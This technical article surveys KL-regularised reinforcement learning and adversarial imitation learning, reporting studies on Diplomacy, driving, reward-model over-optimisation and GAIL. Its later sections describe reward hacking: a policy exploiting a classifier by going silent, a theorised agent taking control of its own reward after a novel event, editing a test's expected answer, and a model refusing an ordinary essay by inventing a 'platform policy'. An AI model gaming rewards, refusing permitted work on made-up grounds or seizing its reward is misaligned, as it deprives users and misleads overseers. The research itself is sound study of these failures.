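Diplomacy is harder because it involves cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and move simultaneously, and a player often needs another's support. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must infer intentions from moves. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, calculates on each turn how well each action would do against the likely actions of the other players. With $Q(a)$ for the average value of an action and $\tau$ for the human-imitating policy, its choice approaches

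$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. At $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. At $\lambda=0.001$ it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and about 6% on prediction. A mild anchor thus made play both stronger and more human.

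These results concern search with fixed models. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the anchor during training as well. Its agent, Diplodocus, learns by playing against itself, and a frozen imitator of human play anchors every player's choices. Players differ in how closely they follow the imitator, so the method draws $\lambda$ for each player from a range of values. In actual games, Diplodocus assumes that the other players have values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it uses 0.0001 for itself, which is close to pure reward-seeking. On the opening turn it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

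The team tested four agents in 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor for some players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
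| BRBot | Best response to human imitators | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA got this result even though the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. It had learned to play well with copies of itself, and people play differently. A variant of DORA that started from a human imitator, but had no penalty, also moved away from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and kept predicting human moves well.

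Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or to separate it clearly from BRBot, which has no penalty on its own play and simply learns to do well against imitators. In a larger test against a mixture of other agents, the two versions of Diplodocus did clearly better, at 28% and 29% compared with 18% for BRBot. Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High therefore seem to owe much of their strength to a realistic model of the other players, and less to any restriction on their own final choices, whereas a language model with a KL penalty has only the restriction.

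Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied an anchor to simulated traffic. They trained an imitator on 200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving. It matched recorded actions at least 97% of the time but reached its destination in only about half of simulated runs, because small errors accumulated. They then trained a policy by PPO with every car under its control, using the loss

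$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\tau$ is the imitator. This is forward KL, so it mainly penalises the policy for neglecting what the imitator would do. The reward was 1 for coming within two metres of the destination in time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky deliberately left out rewards for keeping a safe distance or obeying traffic rules, so that such behaviour would have to come from the human data.

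In 10,000 new scenes, the KL penalty made little difference when the policy drove every car. Cars reached their destination 86.7% of the time with it and 85.7% without it. The penalty helped more when the policy drove one car among recordings of human drivers. The policy trained with it reached its destination 76.3% of the time and collided 14.7% of the time, while plain PPO, trained without human data, reached its destination 67.4% of the time and collided 27.3% of the time. Both policies faced the same recordings, but recorded drivers cannot react to the car, so this test only approximates sharing a road with people.

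The anchored policy also drove more like the people in the training scenes. At $\lambda=0.06$, its average displacement from the recorded path was 0.54, against 1.32 for plain PPO, and its rate of reaching the destination was only 1 point lower. With a light penalty, training on the reward could still correct errors that the imitator had learned. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the actions had to be inferred from noisy positions, whereas the anchored policy left the road in 2% to 4% of training runs.

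## What a KL penalty fails to stop

In the driving and game experiments, the reward was the real outcome. When the reward is only a proxy, the penalty must also keep the policy away from outputs that the proxy scores too highly. It can fail at this even when the measured divergence is small.

### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

KL divergence averages the log ratio over the policy's own outputs, so an output that the policy seldom produces adds little to it, however large the ratio. Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of output once in a million times and the policy produces it 1% of the time, with everything else in the same proportions as before. The divergence is

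$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08\ \text{nats}.$$

The output has become 10,000 times likelier, at less than a quarter of the cost of moving a yes-or-no choice from 50% to 90%.

Whether the change gains more reward than it loses to the KL penalty depends on how high the reward for such outputs can go. If the proxy reward follows a standard normal distribution under the reference model, the top millionth of outputs score about 5 on average, and producing them 1% of the time raises the average reward by 0.05. If instead the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, the top millionth starts at 1,000 and averages 2,000, so the same change raises the average reward by 20. In this case, rarer outputs can raise the average more with a smaller divergence. The top trillionth averages 2 million, so producing those outputs 0.01% of the time raises the average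 reward by 200 and adds only 0.002 nats of KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed reward. A reward $U$ is heavy-tailed if the probability of high values falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{st}\,P(U>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

Their theorem takes any such distribution of rewards under the reference model, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$. There is then a policy with an average reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\varepsilon$. The proof raises the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, while the divergence is at most

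$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{P(U>t)}.$$

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can reproduce any distribution over texts token by token.

The proxy reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. By a second theorem, if $V$ is light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small change in its average. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the reference model on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

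Light-tailed rewards are much safer. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain in reward grows no faster than the square root of the divergence. For a normal distribution the limit is $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ standard deviations, so a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the reward by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero, so weakening the penalty does no harm.

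Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. A small open reward model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the scores that a larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

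These reward models therefore seem to lack the extreme scores that the theorem requires, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when designers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and keep the divergence at the target by letting its other answers get worse.

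A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 used in RLVR, prevents this failure. Clipping an unbounded reward also prevents it but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would receive no extra reward or penalty for gains or losses beyond the clipping limits.

Another remedy is to change the divergence. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio,

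$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

so a single enormous ratio can dominate it. In the one-in-a-million example it is 4.6 nats, where KL is 0.08. In the one-in-a-trillion example it rises to 9.2 nats, while KL falls to 0.002. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in reward for a class of heavy tails, those that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1. The power law in the example is heavier still, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through particular tokens, Rényi penalties of higher order kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

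### Simple behaviour in new situations

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is bounded, because the reference model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from person to imitator, which SFT minimises, is only 0.01 nats. A policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Even a policy that takes the action every time has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL has no triangle inequality, so the person and the policy can both be close to the imitator and still be far from each other.

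In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has reason to leave some probability on actions that people would never take, because the data can't rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that mixes every computable model of human behaviour. It gives a model whose program is $\ell$ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler models start with more weight, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people.

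Their main theorem concerns the moment when some event $E$ happens for the first time. From then on, there is a policy whose expected reward is as close to the maximum as one likes and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, has a limit of about

$$\Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K(c)\ \text{bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward function, the number $c$ sets the target reward, and $d$ is a small constant. One bit is 0.69 nats.

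The proof pairs each model of human behaviour with a variant that acts identically until $E$ occurs and then pursues reward. Writing this switch into the program takes about $\Delta$ extra bits, so the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Since $E$ has never happened, the two have made identical predictions so far, and the human data has not changed their relative weight. When $E$ happens, the imitator still assigns at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to reward-seeking. If the switch took 20 bits, a policy could turn to reward-seeking permanently with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats.

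The limit does not depend on how long the policy acts or how much data the imitator has seen. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened do happen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. In the worst case they consider, a capable agent waits for an unprecedented event and then takes control of its own reward, although nobody in its data did anything similar.

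No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. In each 256-token conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy with Mixtral as its reference model wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because either the policy found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a hard limit on total divergence into the policy's architecture and raised it gradually to 10 or 20 nats.

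With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards added up over the conversation, so many empty exchanges earned more than a few friendly ones. The policy switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it could not enforce silence completely, but it used most of its KL budget trying. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep meeting a student's remarks with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

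They had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

Longer conversations with the same total KL budget lowered the divergence per token, but the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The policy has to use divergence on the switch to empty replies only once, and every further exchange takes place after it.

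The experiment confirms that a policy can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people don't show while incurring only a small KL penalty. Silence was simple and happened to score well with this classifier, so the experiment does not confirm that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator gives them 0.6 and 0.1. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A limit on the policy's divergence from this imitator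 is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator, and it rules out any action the demonstrator never takes.

This protection requires a person to be available whenever the plausible models disagree, although the probability of a request for help tends to zero over time. It could also prevent a policy from improving on people in unfamiliar ways. More importantly, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its members might miss the same possibility.

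They also don't think another divergence would solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation, the best policy adds probability only to the actions with the highest reward, even if the reference is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

### Ordinary over-optimisation

The failures so far need extreme rewards or new situations. A policy can also exploit a reward model gradually in familiar tasks, as it did with the Reddit summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a model in place of human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled comparisons, from which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked the gold reward.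 With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, it followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold reward rises, reaches a peak and then falls. According to this formula, the whole gain is gone when the divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold scores. Larger policies started out better but over-optimised by about the same amount.

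Gao and colleagues found that adding KL penalties of different strengths did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run earlier. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

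A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Cohen and colleagues observed something similar, in that a policy allowed little divergence uses it on something simple. *ODIN* (2024), a study of reward models that favour long answers, reports that a stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but also kept the policy closer to the SFT model and lowered its win score against that model. Once the researchers clipped the rewards, the strength of the penalty made little difference.

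In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores without reasoning first, then used these smaller judges to reward policies. Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Training against a larger Qwen3 judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

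One experiment tested whether a KL penalty would help, using the study's largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, and a Llama policy with 8 billion. At every weight tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), the policy hacked the judge in a similar way. GRPO, the training algorithm, may have contributed. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of outputs, so when the outputs for a prompt all score nearly the same, it amplifies small differences in reward while the penalty's weight, $\beta$, stays fixed. A weight of 0.1 can then restrain the policy much less than one might expect.

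Other experiments show a large benefit from the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation task, with an ordinary reward model and with a "pessimistic" one. They made the second reward model pessimistic by repeatedly drawing 64 summaries from the SFT model, picking the one the reward model scored highest, and training the reward model to lower that score relative to a reference summary while still predicting the recorded human preferences. This targets the outputs that the reward model is most likely to overrate. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the policy's summary to the human one, with the divergence from the SFT model in brackets.

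| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy trained with the penalty improved on the SFT model's 25.6%, while the one trained without it was far worse. This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues. The unpenalised policy was more than 190 nats from its starting point, and if the penalty works like early stopping, stopping that run near 9 nats might have done as well. The comparison shows that a penalty is better than unrestrained training, but not that it is better than stopping early.

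With the pessimistic reward model, the policy did best without a penalty, at a divergence almost ten times as large. A policy can therefore move far from the SFT model without reward hacking, though that distance may itself be a problem for someone who wants to preserve human style as well as quality.

Several recent papers conclude that correcting the reward is better than restricting the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as "a last-resort hedge". Under the penalty, the policy still maximises the same faulty reward, but within a smaller region. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps a restriction but moves it from tokens to the reward model's internal representation of whole outputs, which leaves the policy freer to vary its wording. Both approaches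 address reward hacking, but neither favours outputs closer to human data when the reward is equal.

### Gradient regularisation against KL

Gradient regularisation, introduced above, does not change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested it on school mathematics and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also compared the policy's final answers with reference answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the policy's answer.

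| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, and gradient regularisation helped more. All the runs used early stopping, including those without a penalty, so the KL penalty's benefit is hard to explain as early stopping alone. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning that their result might depend on the training settings.

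When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularisation had its largest advantage with the less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, resetting the reference did slightly better. Gradient regularisation adds little to the total training time, because generating answers takes most of it. In a mathematics experiment, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

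However, gradient regularisation relies on overrated outputs sitting at sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the policy lowers the reward quickly. If a reward model consistently overrates a broad class of outputs, such as all long answers, the peak may be flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could then even cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

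### Signs to watch for

Training software usually reports one average divergence per update, which hides where in an output the policy diverges. Cohen and colleagues also measured the divergence at each point in the conversation. Their policies used a large share of the budget in the first few replies, establishing a pattern of silence. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral predicted another, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. A curve that starts high and then drops to near zero can therefore mean that the policy has created a context in which the reference model predicts unusual behaviour. The later part of such an episode looks safe by this measure even if no person would have reached that point.

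A small average KL divergence per token can also add up to a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 2,000-token answer is 20 nats, as much as for the policy that learned to stay silent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of the total, which matters most for agents that act over many steps.

Total KL divergence counts every nat equally, whatever change in behaviour it reflects. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can transform a policy's behaviour. Altering the expected answer in a test file, for example, may take only a few tokens. The total is also a poor way to compare methods. Picking the best of 1,000 samples from the reference model produces a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning needs far more to reach the same reward.

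The KL divergence can be tiny when extreme rewards are rare, so catching them requires a different check. In the earlier example, the average reward rises by 20 while 99% of outputs stay the same. A histogram of rewards, or the highest-scoring outputs in each batch, would reveal the other 1%. Ackermann and colleagues found another early sign in a run with a language model judge, where the gradient grew larger as hacking began.

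The most direct sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the gold reward falls, but this sign appears only if the policy can't fool the gold reward too. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on judges that reason before scoring, and the gold judge's scores for these policies kept rising as well. One of these models, asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, refused by citing a "platform policy" against it, then invented the text of that policy and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high marks, and rewriting its instructions to target the trick did not help. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, ahead of several much larger models. The researchers discovered the strategy by reading the outputs, and found it in every one of the more than 100 they inspected.

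## Building a reward from a discriminator trained on human data

Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher model stayed close to its reference model, Mixtral, but not to real teachers. A discriminator trained on real lessons should easily distinguish empty replies from human ones, because people almost never write empty replies. To use the discriminator's output as a reward, designers have to train the discriminator and the teacher model against each other.

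### The training loop

The basic procedure is GAIL, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It starts with recorded demonstrations, a policy and a discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that its input is human. (The original paper uses $D$ for the opposite probability.) Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator briefly to tell these records from the demonstrations.
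3. Convert the discriminator's score for each recorded action into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

The second step uses cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\ln D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\ln(1-D)].$$

If an output has frequency $\rho$ in the human data and $\pi$ among the policy's outputs, it contributes $\rho\ln D+\pi\ln(1-D)$ to the discriminator's objective. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\rho/D-\pi/(1-D)$, which is zero at the optimal value given earlier, $D^*=\rho/(\rho+\pi)$. Then $D^*/(1-D^*)=\rho/\pi$, so $D/(1-D)$ from a well-trained discriminator estimates the density ratio.

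Suppose people open their emails with "Hi" 60% of the time, "Hello" 30% and "Dear" 10%, while the policy uses them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. The optimal discriminator scores are $0.6/0.7$, $0.3/0.4$ and $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.86, 0.75 and 0.11.

If the discriminator stopped learning at this point, the best policy would always write "Hi", which is no more human than always writing "Dear". Continuing to train the discriminator prevents this. Once the policy writes "Hi" 80% of the time and "Hello" and "Dear" 10% each, "Hello" scores highest at 0.75, followed by "Dear" at 0.5 and "Hi" at 0.43. When the policy uses each greeting as often as humans do, every score is 0.5 and no greeting has an advantage.

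The policy must therefore change slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. GAIL ensures this by limiting the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. In control tasks, the discriminator usually receives a state and an action, so the frequencies in the formula are occupancy measures.

### From score to reward

Researchers have used several formulas to convert the score into a reward. The table shows four of them for the email example, along with the reward each formula gives every greeting once the policy matches people exactly. "Midpoint" means the average of the human and policy distributions.

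| Reward | "Hi" | "Hello" | "Dear" | At a match | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln D$ | −0.15 | −0.29 | −2.20 | −0.69 | KL, from midpoint to human |
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 1.95 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | 1.79 | 1.10 | −2.08 | 0 | KL, from policy to human |
| $D$ | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.5 | Vincze–Le Cam |

The original GAIL reward is $-\ln(1-D)$. A successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $\ln(\rho/\pi)$, the log of the ratio of the human data's density to the policy's. This reward penalises the same divergence as the usual KL penalty, with human data in place of the reference model.

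A reward corresponds to a divergence only if the discriminator stays fixed while the policy takes a step. During that step, the reward for an output should equal the rate at which the divergence falls as that output becomes more frequent. For the KL divergence from policy to human data, this rate is $\ln(\rho/\pi)$ minus a constant, which has no effect when each run receives a single reward. Conversely, any reward that always rises with $\rho/\pi$ corresponds to some divergence that is smallest when the policy matches the human data.

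For plain $D$, this calculation gives the KL divergence from the human distribution to the midpoint. Substituting the optimal discriminator into the average reward instead gives $\tfrac12-\tfrac14V$, where $V=\sum(\rho-\pi)^2/(\rho+\pi)$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In the email example, $V$ is 1.00 and the average reward is 0.25. Both divergences are bounded and reach zero only when the two distributions match.

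The two calculations can also give very different results. A variant called FAIRL uses the reward $-(\rho/\pi)\ln(\rho/\pi)$, which comes from inserting the density ratio into the definition of KL divergence from human to policy. In the email example this gives −10.8 for "Hi", −3.3 for "Hello" and 0.26 for "Dear", so the next policy step would make "Dear" even more common. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) dropped FAIRL after it performed much worse than the other rewards in a first round of experiments in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They suspect the cause was the very large values it can produce.

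### Rewards that depend on the length of a run

In a task with many steps, the policy collects a reward at each step, so adding a constant to the reward can favor longer or shorter runs. With $-\ln(1-D)$, the reward is always positive, so longer runs tend to earn more, while $\ln D$ is always negative, so a policy can limit its losses by ending a run early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that these biases can outweigh the incentive to imitate.

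Their example has a start, a halfway point and a goal, and the expert reaches the goal in two steps. Another policy returns once from the halfway point to the start before finishing, so it takes four steps. A discriminator trained on these two routes scores the first step at 0.5, the final step at two thirds and the step back at zero. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ and a discount of 0.99 per step, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the policy collect the reward for the first step twice.

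The reward $\ln D$ has the opposite problem: it is always negative, so it can favour ending a run early. A robot that imitates human walking perfectly scores 0.5 at every step, for a reward of −0.69. Over a long run with the same discount, its total approaches −69. A robot that immediately throws itself to the ground, with a move that the discriminator scores at 0.01, ends the run with a total of −4.6. The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy actions. The policy may therefore learn to end runs early before it learns to imitate.

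Such a bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The reward was 0.69 at every step whatever the robot did, so the policy could increase its total reward only by keeping the robot upright longer. It reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, and did better than a policy trained directly to predict the expert's actions.

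These formulas implicitly give zero reward for the time after a run ends. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an "absorbing state", which the policy enters at the end of a run and never leaves. The discriminator scores it like any other state. A policy that falls early spends far more time there than the expert does, so the discriminator learns to give the state a low score. If the expert finishes quickly, a policy that wanders spends less time there than the expert, so the score is high.

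They tested this on a simulated robot arm with 600 demonstrations from people using virtual reality controllers. The arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. Training with $-\ln(1-D)$ and no absorbing state failed completely, while their full method learned the tasks quickly. Orsini and colleagues found the same bias on five tasks where longer runs tended to perform better. Without an absorbing state, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, but adding the state removed this advantage.

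*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this remedy turns a finite task into an endless one and requires changes to the environment. Designers can also avoid the problem by making every run the same length. A discriminator that scores each complete text once, like the one Damani and colleagues used, doesn't create this bias, because a longer text earns no extra rewards.

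### GAIL against behavioural cloning

In control tasks, the counterpart of SFT is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares behavioural cloning with GAIL on nine simulated tasks. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows some of the average scores, where higher is better.

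| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest when demonstrations were scarce and the body was hard to control. Unlike cloning, GAIL lets the policy practise in the unfamiliar states its own errors lead to. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm that moves to a target, and giving GAIL a bonus for varied actions only partly closed the gap.

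The reward's bias towards long runs may have helped GAIL on Hopper and Humanoid, because those runs end when the robot falls. It can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where runs have a fixed length. The researchers also kept only one in every 20 recorded steps of the demonstrations to make imitation harder, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is trained on the full recordings.

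GAIL also needs far more interaction with the environment. The Humanoid policy trained for 75 million steps, in 1,500 iterations of 50,000. Kostrikov and colleagues cut this by an average factor of 10 by reusing samples from earlier versions of the policy.

Later comparisons are less favourable to discriminators. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compares a range of algorithms, tuned automatically in the same setup, and its main recommendation is to consider methods without adversarial training. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) disagrees, citing benchmarks in which adversarial methods often did as well as the alternatives or better. It adds that discriminators are easier to use when the demonstrations don't include actions.

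Most of these studies measure success by the task's own reward, which GAIL does not use in training. A policy that matches the expert's score therefore counts as a good imitator even if it behaves very differently. This is a reasonable test when the aim is competence, but it provides little evidence of whether a discriminator preserves human style or variety.

### What changes with human demonstrations

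Demonstrations from a trained policy are easy to collect, and most research has relied on them. Orsini and colleagues tested whether conclusions from such data also hold for human demonstrations. They varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. They rated each choice by the 95th percentile of performance across random settings of all the others, which is roughly the performance a designer could expect after trying 13 configurations.

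Two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door or hammer a nail, had both human demonstrations and artificial ones from a trained policy. The AIRL reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ worked best with the artificial demonstrations, but $-\ln(1-D)$ was better with the human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation (restrictions that make it harder for a network to memorise its training examples) also worked better with human data. Hiding the actions from the discriminator helped too, whereas the actions were useful on most tasks with artificial demonstrations.

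Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People pause to think, so they may do nothing in a given state on one occasion and move decisively from the same state on another. In these recordings, they could also stop once they considered the task complete, while the policy had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Some human recordings were longer than that. The policy may have had to move at a different speed from the person, and no policy could have matched the human distribution exactly.

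The choice of divergence then matters more. With a perfect discriminator, the AIRL reward gives an infinite penalty for visiting a state that people never visit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so a few unavoidable differences can't dominate training. Orsini and colleagues think this bound is why $-\ln(1-D)$ did better with human data. Their evidence comes from only two tasks, and some of the hammer recordings scored so low that the person may have failed. Still, a designer who wants to keep a policy close to human behavior has reason to distrust a method tested only on artificial experts.

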